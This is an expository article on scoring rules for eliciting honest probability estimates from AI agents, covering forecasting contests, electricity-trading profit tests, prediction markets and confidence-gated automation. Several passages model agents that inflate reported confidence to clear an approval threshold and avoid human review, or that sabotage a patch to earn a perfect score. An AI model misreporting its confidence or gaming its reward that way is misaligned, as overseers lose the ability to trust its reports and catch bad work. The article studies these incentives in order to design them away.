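# Eliciting honest probability estimates from AI systems that act on them

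## What a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees, and on what conditions

A scoring rule is a formula that computes a reward from a stated probability and the outcome that followed. Meteorologists, economists and organisers of forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to grade forecasters and to give them a reason to state the probabilities they actually hold. Scoring rules are an obvious candidate for doing the same with AI systems that forecast the results of their own work.

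Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on its own, has written a patch for a bug. The agent states a probability r that the patch works (its report), and the operator deploys the patch if r is high enough. Let p be the probability the agent itself assigns to the patch working (its belief). The operator wants r to equal p but sees only r and, later, whether the patch works. A single failure does not refute a report of 0.7, or even one of 0.99. The operator therefore cannot catch a false report directly, and has to arrange the rewards so that the agent has no reason to make one.

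The problem of getting forecasters to report honest probabilities is older than AI. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the requirement in 1956. In a letter about that work, McCarthy (1981) described paying a weatherman based on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, with the payoff rule chosen so that "he will tell you his actual subjective probabilities".

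Let x be 1 if the patch works and 0 if it fails, and let S(r, x) be the reward for report r when the outcome is x. A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected reward than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. A rule that always gives ten points is proper but not strictly proper, and it is useless for eliciting honest estimates because every report earns the same reward.

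The Brier score is minus the squared gap between report and outcome, −(r − x)². An agent with belief p expects

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not contain r, so the agent's report does not affect it. The term −(r − p)² is zero at r = p and negative everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Suppose p = 0.7, and this is also the true chance that the patch works. An honest report scores −0.09 if the patch works and −0.49 if it fails, for an average of −0.21. A report of 0.9 scores −0.01 or −0.81, for an average of −0.25. The exaggerated report scores higher in the seven cases out of ten where the patch works, but its losses in the other three outweigh those gains. The difference in average score is only 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 0, and because it grows with the square of the exaggeration, overstating by 0.01 lowers the average by only 0.0001.

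The log score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, so it is log r if the patch works and log(1 − r) if it fails. The expected score is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. With natural logarithms and p = 0.7, an honest report averages about −0.61 and a report of 0.9 averages about −0.76. The log score penalizes false certainty far more than the Brier score does, since an agent that reports 1 and is wrong loses infinitely many points instead of one.

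### Every strictly proper rule comes from a convex curve

Both scores belong to an infinite family, and one picture covers all of it. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the belief is p. For the Brier score G(p) = −p(1 − p), a shallow bowl that reaches zero at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. For the log score G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Both curves are strictly convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve runs above it. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that this holds generally, making rigorous a result that Leonard Savage had sketched in 1971. Take any bounded, strictly convex G with slope G′ and set

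S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

The expected score of report r under belief p is then G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at r. Because G is strictly convex, its curve lies above each tangent except at the point of contact. An honest report therefore has an expected score of G(p), and any other report has a lower one.

The converse also holds. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, the expected score from reporting honestly is the highest of these lines at each p, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. So every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events belongs to the family.

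A second description, which Gneiting and Raftery take from the statistician Mark Schervish, is closer to the operator's decision. It involves a crowd of operators, each with a cutoff q, who deploy the patch if r is above their cutoff. An operator who holds back a working patch loses 1 − q, and one who deploys a broken patch loses q. Under mild conditions, every proper score is the negative of the total loss of some such crowd, up to a constant that depends only on the outcome. The Brier score corresponds to a crowd whose cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the log score, the cutoffs are concentrated near 0 and 1, with density proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). The rule is strictly proper exactly when every interval between 0 and 1, however short, contains some of the crowd's cutoffs. If every operator has the cutoff 0.8, the rule is still proper, but an agent that believes 0.85 gets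 the same score for reporting 0.85 as for reporting 0.99. Using the profit from acting on a forecast as its score can create the same problem.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the agent's reward is the probability it gave to what happened, which is r if the patch works and 1 − r if it fails. This is the log score without the logarithm. The expected reward is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r, which is linear in r, so the agent does best by reporting 1 if its belief p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half. At p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected reward of 0.58, compared with 0.66 for a report of 0.9 and 0.70 for a report of 1. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that it has the same fault for forecasts of continuous quantities, where it rewards forecasters for putting too much probability on the values they think most likely.

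A strictly proper rule guarantees only that an agent expects its best score from reporting r = p, however unfounded p is. It doesn't ensure that the agent gathers more information, a problem that *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) treats separately from honesty. Suppose the coding agent starts at 0.5, and running a test suite would move its belief to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance. If we add one point to the Brier score so that it runs from 0 to 1, running the tests raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.8125. The agent will therefore run them only if it would give up less than 0.0625 points to avoid the effort. A cruder rule from the same paper gives a score of 1 if the report was on the right side of one half and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the same tests raise the expected score from 0.5 to 0.75, which is four times the incentive within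 the same range of scores. However, the rule doesn't elicit precise probabilities, since an agent that believes 0.75 expects the same score from reporting 0.6 or 0.9.

### What the proof takes for granted

The Brier calculation varies r while holding p fixed, which is valid only if the forecaster cannot influence the event. McCarthy assumed in 1956 that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever asked for the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote this line and note that most work on scoring rules since then has made the same assumption. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) states a modern version of the condition, called "action-neutrality", which requires that the distribution of the outcome used in the score not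 depend on the adviser's report. The condition holds, for instance, if the principal decides before reading the report, or scores the report against a proxy fixed in advance.

If the agent can change p, it can also change the term −p(1 − p), which is highest when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. So an agent that can tamper with its own patch can break it, honestly report 0, and get a perfect score. The same opportunity exists, in a subtler form, whenever a forecast changes the event it is about.

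The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must choose between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it. An ordinary scoring rule then leaves the forecaster with a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Under the Brier score, as computed above, raising an honest report of 0.7 to 0.9 worsens the expected score by 0.04, so any kickback worth more than that, in the units of the score, is enough to make lying worthwhile.

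Suppose the forecaster sells umbrellas and gains from rain regardless of where the mayor holds the ceremony. That gain adds a term to the expected reward, but the term does not contain r, so the best report stays the same. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, confirm that if a forecaster values money linearly, the elicited probability equals the belief even when the forecaster has other stakes in the event. If the forecaster values money nonlinearly, such stakes can make the elicited probability differ from the belief. The kickback is different because whether the forecaster receives it depends on the report. From here on, "stake" means a gain or loss that the report itself brings about.

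The guarantee also requires an outcome to score whichever report is made, because the claim that r = p beats every alternative compares expected scores across all possible reports. Boutilier's example meets this condition, since everyone can see whether it rained, whichever venue the mayor chose. Boutilier distinguishes this from models in which the principal observes an outcome only after taking the matching decision. A patch that the operator shelves belongs with those models, because nobody learns whether it would have worked.

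### Prizes and risk aversion

Finally, the proof assumes that the forecaster wants the highest average score and values every extra point equally. Forecasting contests often break this assumption because they give the prize to whoever comes top. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe that an event has a chance of 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a chance of 0.2. If the first forecaster instead reports anything above 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, which they believe has a chance of 0.8. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, held on the data-science platform Kaggle, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well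 as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule for picking the winner makes a contest strictly truthful unless it involves chance. A deterministic contest has finitely many possible results, but each forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some false reports must do as well as the true one. They propose a lottery instead, in which each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning the prize. That chance rises or falls with the gap between the forecaster's own score and the average score of the others. The scoring rule must be strictly proper, with scores bounded between 0 and 1. In the example, with one point added to the Brier score, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has about a 0.505 chance of winning by reporting 0.8 and about a 0.494 chance by reporting 0.95.

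Those figures also show that the lottery on a single event is close to a coin toss, so it does little to identify the better forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1. Honest reporting remains the best strategy in this version if forecasters do not treat information about one event as information about another.

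Risk aversion pushes reports the other way, towards the middle. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst who believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75 receives 100[1 − (r − x)²], the Brier score in units of money. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 earns 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy had found by 1970 that, at least for the utility functions they examined, risk-averse forecasters report something close to an even spread over the outcomes and risk-seeking ones report very sharp distributions.

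A designer who knows how the forecaster values money can fix the problem by choosing payments whose utilities, rather than amounts, form a strictly proper score. Liu and Saona work this out for a standard model in which a payment s has utility −e^(−θs) and θ measures the dislike of risk. A rule is proper for such a forecaster exactly when the quantities e^(−θs) are the tangent lines of a positive concave curve, instead of the convex curve used earlier.

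A designer who doesn't know θ has few options. Liu and Saona prove that a fixed payment schedule that is proper at every degree of risk aversion must either ignore the report or pay more when the outcome reported as more likely occurs than when it doesn't, with both amounts fixed. (Reports of exactly 0 or 1 allow a little more freedom.) The designer therefore learns at most whether the forecaster's probability is above or below one half. Lotteries also avoid this problem. If the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, every forecaster who would rather win than lose wants that chance to be as high as possible, whatever their attitude to risk.

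An AI system that learns to maximise its average reward should value the score linearly, provided that the developer passes the score on unaltered. Developers can easily alter it by accident. For example, a developer who wants to avoid infinite penalties might cut the log score off at −3. An agent that believes an event has probability 0.95 then expects about −0.20 from reporting 0.95 and −0.15 from reporting 1, so it gains by exaggerating. Similarly, a developer who keeps only the best-scoring of several agents gives them the incentives of a winner-take-all contest. But the developer can remove these features of the reward.

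The remaining conditions are harder to restore because the coding agent's report decides whether the operator deploys the patch. If the agent gains anything from deployment, it has a stake in what it reports. If the reported probability is too low, the operator doesn't deploy the patch, and there is no outcome to score. The report can also change the probability that the patch works, for instance when a low number prompts the operator to bring in an engineer, who finds and corrects a mistake.

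## Choosing what to score: the forecast or the profit from acting on it

Instead of using a scoring rule, an operator could pay the coding agent a share of the profit from acting on its forecasts. The operator makes money when the agent's reports lead it to deploy good patches and hold back bad ones. Profit is easy to measure, and it is what the operator ultimately wants. Researchers who forecast electricity prices have compared models by profit for several years, by simulating a battery that trades on each forecast. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) examines a popular version of this test and shows that a forecaster can earn more in it by misstating the uncertainty.

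### How the battery trades

In a day-ahead electricity market, buyers and sellers submit orders for each hour of the following day, and an auction sets one price per hour. A battery owner makes money by charging in a cheap hour and selling in a dear one. The owner has a forecast distribution for each hour's price and follows a quantile-based trading strategy:

1. Find the hour with the lowest median forecast, for buying, and the hour with the highest, for selling.
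2. Choose a number α below one half. In the cheap hour, place an order to buy with a limit at the (1 − α) quantile of the forecast, which is the price that the forecast puts a probability of 1 − α on staying below.
3. In the dear hour, place an order to sell with a limit at the α quantile.
4. Wait for the auction. The buying order fills if the price is at or below its limit, and the selling order fills if the price is at or above its limit. The owner trades at the auction price, whatever the limit was.

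A larger α tightens the limits, so the owner trades less often but at better prices.

Hirsch and Ziel assume that either both orders fill or neither does. In the original strategy, from Uniejewski's *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2024), one order can fill alone. The battery there normally starts the day half full. If only the selling order fills, the battery is empty the next morning, and the owner adds a buying order with no limit. If only the buying order fills, the battery is full, and the owner adds a selling order with no limit.

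Under the simpler assumption, and ignoring energy losses, the expected profit is the chance that both orders fill multiplied by the average price gap on the days when they do. A forecaster who overstates the spread of prices, without moving the medians, raises the buying limit and lowers the selling limit. The orders then fill more often, but the average gap shrinks because the extra trades have higher buying prices or lower selling prices. Whether the false forecast earns more depends on which effect is larger.

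Suppose the two prices are independent and normally distributed, with means of 50 and 100 euros per megawatt-hour and a standard deviation of 10, and α is 0.3. If the forecaster reports honest quantiles, the buy limit is about 55.2 and the sell limit about 94.8. Each order fills with probability 0.7, so both fill on 49% of days. On those days the owner buys at 45.0 and sells at 105.0 on average, a gap of 59.9, so the expected profit is 29.4 euros a day. If the forecaster doubles the stated standard deviation, the limits move to 60.5 and 89.5. Both orders then fill on 73% of days, while the average gap falls only to 55.4, so the expected profit rises to 40.3.

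| True prices and α | Stated spread | Both orders fill | Average profit when they do | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 50 and 100, standard deviation 10, α = 0.3 | half the true spread | 36% | 62.8 | 22.9 |
| | honest | 49% | 59.9 | 29.4 |
| | double | 73% | 55.4 | 40.3 |
| | ten times | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Means 90 and 100, standard deviation 20, α = 0.1 | half the true spread | 55% | 27.6 | 15.1 |
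| | honest | 81% | 17.8 | 14.4 |
| | double | 99% | 10.6 | 10.5 |

In the first market, the honest limits exclude trades that would nearly all have made money, so profit rises as the forecast widens. In the second market, the average gap is only 10 euros and prices vary a lot. Doubling the stated spread there lets in many losing trades and cuts profit by more than a quarter, while halving it raises profit slightly.

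A little algebra explains both cases. Let Δ be the gap between the two means and σ the true standard deviation, and suppose the limits lie z true standard deviations outside the means. The expected profit is

ΔΦ(z)² + 2σφ(z)Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z and φ(z) is its density. This is highest at z = Δ/σ + φ(z)/Φ(z). At that point the buying limit equals the average price at which the owner will sell the electricity if the trade goes through, which makes sense, since buying for less than that is worth doing and buying for more is not. The best limit therefore has nothing to do with α. It is about 100 euros in the first market, far out in the tail of the buying price. In the second it is about 107 euros, roughly the 80% quantile. An honest forecast leads to the best limits in the second market only if α happens to be about 0.2. If α is 0.3, the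 forecaster does best by overstating the spread by about 60%, and if α is 0.1, by stating about two thirds of it.

Hirsch and Ziel found the same pattern in simulations. They drew prices from normal distributions and varied both α and the factor by which they multiplied the forecast's standard deviation. Overdispersed forecasts raised profits when the mean prices were 50 and 100 and the standard deviation was 10, but lowered profits at small α when the means were closer together and prices were more volatile.

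Hirsch and Ziel also varied the correlation between the two prices, using means of 90 and 100, a standard deviation of 20 and correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Higher correlation made it less likely that both orders would fill, because the strategy needs one price to be low enough and the other high enough, and correlated prices tend to move together. Profits also fell, though less for overdispersed forecasts. If the prices are perfectly correlated, the gap is always exactly 10 euros and the trade carries no risk. Yet with α at 0.3 and an honest forecast, the owner trades on only 40% of days and earns an average of 4 euros a day. With a forecast that has twice the true spread, the owner averages 7.1 euros. Perfect correlation is an extreme version of a real pattern, since electricity prices in different hours of the same day tend to rise and fall together.

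### What the published comparisons can and cannot tell apart

None of this proves that the models that won earlier comparisons did so by exaggerating, because electricity price forecasts are usually too narrow. Uniejewski found that the 90% intervals from a standard method, quantile regression averaging, contained the actual price only 84% of the time on both the German and Spanish markets. Uniejewski's new method smooths the regression and gives wider intervals. The best version covered about 88% and also scored best under a proper scoring rule. It earned the highest profits in Spain and was among the top performers in Germany. The wider forecasts were more accurate here, but the trading strategy might have earned more from wider intervals even if they weren't. The largest gain over trading without limits was 3.5%, on the Spanish market, using the 94% interval (an α of 0.03), which sets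 limits so loose that they rule out very few trades.

Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, took the strategy from an earlier version of Uniejewski's paper and applied it to 554 days of German prices. They compared twelve combinations of forecasting models. They graded the forecasts directly with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score to the event "the price is below t" and adds up the results over every t. The combination with the best CRPS earned the most at only one of five settings of α, though the differences were small. At the tightest limits, it made 11,924 euros and the top earner made 12,210. Nitka and Weron suggest that the combination with the best CRPS was weak in the lowest few percentiles, which matter much more for some trades than for the average score.

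A third study gives more direct evidence that the strategy rewards width. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, simulated a German trader who each day uses whichever of nine models did best over the previous 30 days. They compared six criteria for choosing the model. At almost every interval width from 50% to 98%, the trader made the most profit per megawatt-hour by counting how often both prices had fallen on the right side of the trading limits. That criterion does not penalize width, so a forecaster who always gave absurdly wide distributions would get a perfect score. It beat every criterion based on the pinball loss, a proper score for quantiles.

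Hirsch and Ziel then ran seven models of their own on German data, training on prices from 2015 to 2018 and testing on prices from 2019 to 2023. Their best group of models, which forecast the full distribution of each hour's price from fuel costs, demand and past prices, had a CRPS of −10.8, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Two simpler regression models scored −13.2 and −13.5, and a climatology forecast, which draws past prices at random, scored −56.3. Under quantile-based trading, the best group also made the most money in total and climatology the least, so the flaw in the strategy did not overturn the ranking.

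Other measures were harder to interpret. The simpler regressions earned more per megawatt-hour when the trading interval was narrow, but the best group earned more when it was wide. As the climatology forecast's interval grew past about 65%, its orders filled more often and total profit rose, but profit per megawatt-hour fell because the overdispersed forecast led to more losing trades. For all models, it was less common for both orders to fill than it would have been if prices in different hours were independent.

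The researchers who built these models were trying to forecast well, and none of them adjusted a forecast to suit the strategy. But an AI system trained directly on the profit would get a higher reward in the first market of the table each time it widened its forecast.

### Profit is a proper score if the action is the best response

Realised profit is a proper score in one important case, when the operator always takes the action that would maximise expected profit if the report were true. If the forecaster believes p, an honest report leads the operator to take the action with the highest expected profit under p. Reporting r instead leads to the action that is best for r, which cannot have a higher expected profit under p. The forecaster therefore cannot raise its expected profit by lying.

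Quantile-based trading is not even proper, because its limits are not the best response to the forecast. In the 50-and-100 market, a trader who believed the honest forecast and wanted the highest expected profit would set a buying limit of about 100 euros, but the rule sets it at 55.2. The exaggerating forecaster earns more because the exaggeration compensates for this error.

For some bets, a quantile is the right thing to look at. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes a bettor who loses a fixed wager if some quantity turns out below a threshold and wins a fixed amount if it turns out above. If the wager is 3 and the net winnings are 7, the bet is worth taking when the chance of exceeding the threshold is more than 0.3, which means the 0.7 quantile lies above the threshold. It doesn't matter how far above the threshold the outcome falls. The battery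 owner's profit, by contrast, depends on the size of the price gap, so the average selling price matters.

Hirsch and Ziel propose replacing the quantile rule with a best response. The forecaster supplies many simulated days, each with prices for all 24 hours, so the forecast includes the correlations between hours. The trader calculates what each possible pair of trades would earn on each simulated day, picks the pair with the best average (or the best value of some measure of risk), and places orders without limits.

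Even then, profit is seldom a strictly proper score, because many different forecasts lead to the same action. Hirsch and Ziel show this in their second proposition with a battery that charges fully in one hour and discharges in another. A trader maximizing expected profit needs to know only which hour will have the lowest average price and which later hour will have the highest. The forecasts for the other 22 hours can be far off, and the battery will still earn exactly what it would with a perfect forecast, as long as those forecast prices stay between the two extremes. If the trader also cares about risk, errors in the forecast variances and correlations can cancel out, so that a false forecast gives the right risk for the trade.

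The forecasts in this example are harmless only as long as the battery stays the same. Hirsch and Ziel used the same kind of forecast to choose trades for batteries that take two or four hours to charge. Those batteries require trading in more hours, including ones where the forecast is wrong, and the resulting trades were far from the best available.

The argument for properness also holds only if the trader maximises the same average profit on which the forecaster is paid. In the German study, when the trader did maximise expected profit, the models with the best CRPS also earned the most. Hirsch and Ziel then made the trader risk-averse, maximising the average return over the worst tenth, quarter or half of days. For the worst tenth and the worst quarter, the highest profits went to one of the simpler regressions, with a CRPS of −13.5. That model badly understated the risk. Actual returns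 fell below the level it gave for the worst one day in ten on about one day in three. For the best of the full-distribution models, this happened on 16 to 19% of days. A cautious trader who receives an overconfident forecast takes more risk than intended, which often raises average profit. Hirsch and Ziel conclude that total profit is not a suitable way to compare forecasts for a risk-averse user.

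### Drawing the cost at random after the report

The coding agent example shows how to restore strictness. Suppose a working patch is worth 1 to the operator, a broken one is worth nothing, and deploying either costs c. The best response is to deploy if r is at least c. Deploying earns a profit of x − c, where x is again the outcome (1 or 0), and not deploying earns 0. If c is always 0.8, this is the earlier case of a single cutoff, and profit is proper but not strictly proper.

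Now suppose the operator draws c at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and does so after the agent has reported. The agent's expected payoff is the average of p − c over all the costs at which its report leads to deployment, which run from 0 to r:

∫₀ʳ (p − c) dc = pr − r²/2.

The slope of the payoff in r is p − r, so the payoff rises until r = p and then falls. At p = 0.7, an honest report is worth 0.245 and a report of 0.9 is worth 0.225. Reporting 0.9 commits the operator to deploying at costs between 0.7 and 0.9, which exceed the patch's expected benefit.

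The gap of 0.02 is half the 0.04 that the agent loses under the Brier score for the same exaggeration. This is because, once x is known, the payoff averaged over c is rx − r²/2, which equals half the Brier score plus x/2, and the agent's report does not affect x/2. An operator with a random cost therefore gives the agent the same incentive as one who pays it half the Brier score.

If the operator draws c from some other density w(c), the slope of the expected payoff becomes (p − r)w(r), which gives other proper scores. One operator drawing c at random is equivalent to the crowd of operators described earlier. Ehm and colleagues extend this approach beyond yes-or-no events. They prove that, under mild conditions, every score that rewards honest reports of an average is a weighted mixture of simple investment decisions, in which an investor buys an uncertain return at a fixed price if the forecast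 exceeds that price. Scores for quantiles are mixtures of the all-or-nothing bets described above.

Using a random cost is more practical than computing a Brier score because the operator needs to observe an outcome only when the patch is deployed. A shelved patch earns 0 whether or not it would have worked. However, the operator must really act on the draw. If the true cost is 0.8 and the agent honestly reports 0.7, the operator should shelve the patch, but with a uniform draw the operator will deploy it seven times in ten, losing 0.1 on average each time.

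The operator can reduce the average loss in this example from 0.07 to 0.0035 by using the true cost on 95% of occasions and a uniform draw on the other 5%. But this also gives the agent less incentive to report its exact belief. When the true cost doesn't lie between the agent's belief and its report, the penalty for a false report is now 5% of what it was, so an agent that believes 0.3 and reports 0.5 loses only 0.001 on average. That is enough to keep a perfect maximiser honest, but it may be too little for a system that learns from noisy rewards or gains something else from a higher report.

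### When profit is the better measure

If a user will only ever make one kind of decision, errors that never affect that decision do no harm. Hirsch and Ziel accept this and write that one can even argue that statistical scores are then obsolete, and that the developer should train the whole system, from data to decision, on the results of its decisions. They think the argument is strongest if the application is stable.

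That reply is good for a battery that won't change. It is weaker for quantile-based trading, where the user could earn as much or more by following a better rule with an honest forecast. Accepting the reply also means that the forecast can no longer be taken literally. The forecaster who states ten times the true spread does very well with α at 0.3, but that forecast will badly mislead anyone who uses it for another purpose, such as deciding how much cash to hold in reserve. The same problem arises when an operator uses a coding agent's reports to decide both whether to deploy today and how many engineers to keep on call tomorrow.

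If users expect the costs to change but don't know how, they can compare forecasts at every cost. Ehm and colleagues plot each forecast's average result against the investor's price and call the plot a Murphy diagram. If one forecast does better at every price, it is better under every score in the family. If the curves cross, the diagram shows which users should prefer which forecast.

Hirsch and Ziel recommend using strictly proper scores, checks on decision quality, and realised profit together. They regard agreement among the three as strong evidence for a model, and say disagreement can show where the model is weak.

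### A betting rule that turns accuracy into profit

A more optimistic answer comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A contract's price serves as the market's probability for the event. AI forecasters with better scores than the market have often lost money there. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, argue that they lost because of how they bet, not because accuracy has little to do with profit.

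For every strictly proper score, Gu and colleagues construct a matching rule for how much to buy. Let m be the market price. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the rule is to hold 2(r − m) contracts, selling if the number is negative. If the price doesn't move while the forecaster trades, the profit is

2(r − m)(x − m) = [(m − x)² − (r − x)²] + (r − m)².

The bracket is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's. The last term measures how much the forecaster and the market disagree, and is never negative. So a forecaster whose expected score is better than the market's can expect to profit. In a real market, large orders move the price against the buyer, so Gu and colleagues subtract a third term for that loss. They also prove that no essentially different betting rule gives the same guarantee.

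Familiar betting rules can lose money even when the forecast scores better than the market's. In one of their examples, with three possible outcomes, the market's probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the forecaster's are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the true chances are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster's expected Brier score is slightly better. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for maximizing the growth of wealth, assumes that the forecast is exactly right and loses 0.28 on average for every 1 staked. The new rule earns 0.14, though the sizes of the two bets are not directly comparable.

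The guarantee gives an accurate forecaster a way to make money, but it does not make honesty the most profitable policy. At a fixed price the expected profit is 2(r − m)(p − m), which is linear in r, so anyone who disagrees with the market gains by exaggerating. In another of their examples, the price is 0.5 and the true chance is 0.6. An honest report of 0.6 earns 0.02 on average. A report of 0.9 has a worse Brier score than the market but earns 0.08, because the disagreement term adds 0.16 and the worse score subtracts only 0.08. A report of 1 would earn 0.10. Gu and colleagues state that their result concerns whether a forecaster profits, and that they did not set out to maximise profit.

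Honest reporting is again the forecaster's best strategy if the price rises in the right way as it buys. Some markets use an automated market maker, a program that sells contracts at a price set by a formula. Gu and colleagues show that under such a program, the cost of moving the price exactly cancels the disagreement term, so the profit equals the difference in scores. For the Brier score, the forecaster buys a little at every price from m up to r, which is the random-cost scheme with all the costs used in turn. The largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, match orders between traders instead, so the cancellation isn't guaranteed there.

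For the main test, Gu and colleagues took 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events by 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with a different prompt. They simulated what each forecaster would have earned with a fixed budget, using the buying and selling prices at the time and assuming that the trades didn't move them. Five of the 18 had clearly better Brier scores than the market, and all five returned between 26% and 39% with the Brier rule. Claude Fable 5 returned 29%, of which 12 percentage points came from better scores and 17 from disagreement. For these five, the rule beat simpler ones by wide margins. For example, the best forecaster, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, would have returned 24 percentage points less if it had bet in proportion to a Kelly-style ratio of advantage to odds.

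For the other 13 systems, the Brier rule often did no better than the alternatives. One of them, a version of GPT-5.5, returned 17% even though its forecasts scored worse than the market's, because it gained 32 points from disagreeing with the market and lost only 15 on accuracy. An operator who judged these systems by profit alone would have wrongly concluded that it forecast better than the market.

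In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues held accuracy fixed. They created four artificial forecasters that had the same Brier score but differed in how far and how reliably they departed from the market price. When that score was slightly better than the market's, their returns under the Brier rule ranged from 38% to 49%. When it was worse than the market's, their losses ranged from 30% to 77%.

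Gu and colleagues gave an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours it looked for eligible markets, estimated probabilities with the help of web search, and adjusted its holdings towards what the Brier rule prescribed. One contract was on whether the US president would sign any executive order between 19 and 25 April. The market price implied a 66% chance. The order then in the news dated from 18 April, so the agent cut its estimate from about 77% to 31% and bought 35 "no" contracts at 37 cents each. It sold some of them at 67 cents as the market price moved towards its estimate.

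The agent filled 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and turned the $200 into $360.67, a return of 80%. Gu and colleagues attribute 72 percentage points of that return to better scores than the market's and 8 to disagreement. They ran the trial to see whether the rule could work despite real fees and thin markets, and found that it could. The trial is much less reliable as a measure of the agent's skill, because the return would have been 24% without the three best and three worst trades.

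## Scoring confidence that earns permission to act

An operator who has time to review only some patches can use the coding agent's stated confidence to choose them. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes this arrangement for AI agents in general. The system acts on any answer whose confidence score is above a threshold, and a person reviews the rest. The operator sets the threshold according to how accurate the unreviewed answers must be. The scores in that paper come from estimators that learn to predict whether an answer is correct. An agent that states its own confidence instead has an incentive to state a number above the threshold if it gains something by acting without review.

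Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, calculate how much the agent will exaggerate. In their model the agent's expected payoff is

w_C S(r, p) + w_A q(r) R,

where S(r, p) is the expected proper score of report r under belief p, q(r) is the probability that the operator approves, and R is a task reward between 0 and 1 that the agent collects if it gets approval. The weights w_C and w_A determine how much calibration and autonomy count. The agent receives the score whether or not the operator approves, so someone must find out whether a patch works even after refusing it, for instance by testing it during the review.

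### How far the agent exaggerates

Dividing the payoff by w_C leaves one number that matters, s = w_A R/w_C, which is the value of approval in units of the score. Under the Brier score, and leaving out the term p(1 − p) that the report cannot affect, the agent maximises

−(r − p)² + s q(r).

Suppose the chance of approval equals the report, so q(r) = r. The slope of the payoff is then −2(r − p) + s, which is zero at r = p + s/2. With a stake s of 0.04, every report is 0.02 higher than the belief p, except that beliefs above 0.98 are all reported as 1. An operator who knows the stake can subtract 0.02 from any report below 1 to recover the belief. For other smooth approval rules, the exaggeration is approximately s/2 times the slope of q at p, as long as the stake is small.

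Under the log score, the amount of exaggeration depends on the belief. For a linear rule it is about s p(1 − p), where p is the belief and s is the stake in points of log score. A stake of 0.04 points therefore raises the reported probability by 0.01 when the belief is 0.5, and by less than 0.004 when the belief is 0.9.

Now suppose the operator approves every report of at least 0.8 and nothing else. An agent that believes 0.7 gains 0.04 by reporting 0.8 and loses 0.1² = 0.01 in expected score, so it exaggerates. It has no reason to go above 0.8, which would cost more and gain nothing. In general, an agent below a threshold t exaggerates if

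s > (t − p)²,

which means that its belief is within √s of the threshold. Here √s is 0.2. Every agent with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore reports exactly 0.8, while those below 0.6 and above 0.8 report honestly.

### The cluster at the threshold

This behaviour is visible in the reports, with none between 0.6 and 0.8 and many at exactly 0.8. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fifth of all reports are at 0.8, and only 70% of the patches given that report work. The table shows how the cluster at 0.8 grows with the stake.

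| Stake | Lowest belief reported as 0.8 | Share of all reports at 0.8 | Patches in the cluster that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 10% | 75% |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | 30% | 65% |
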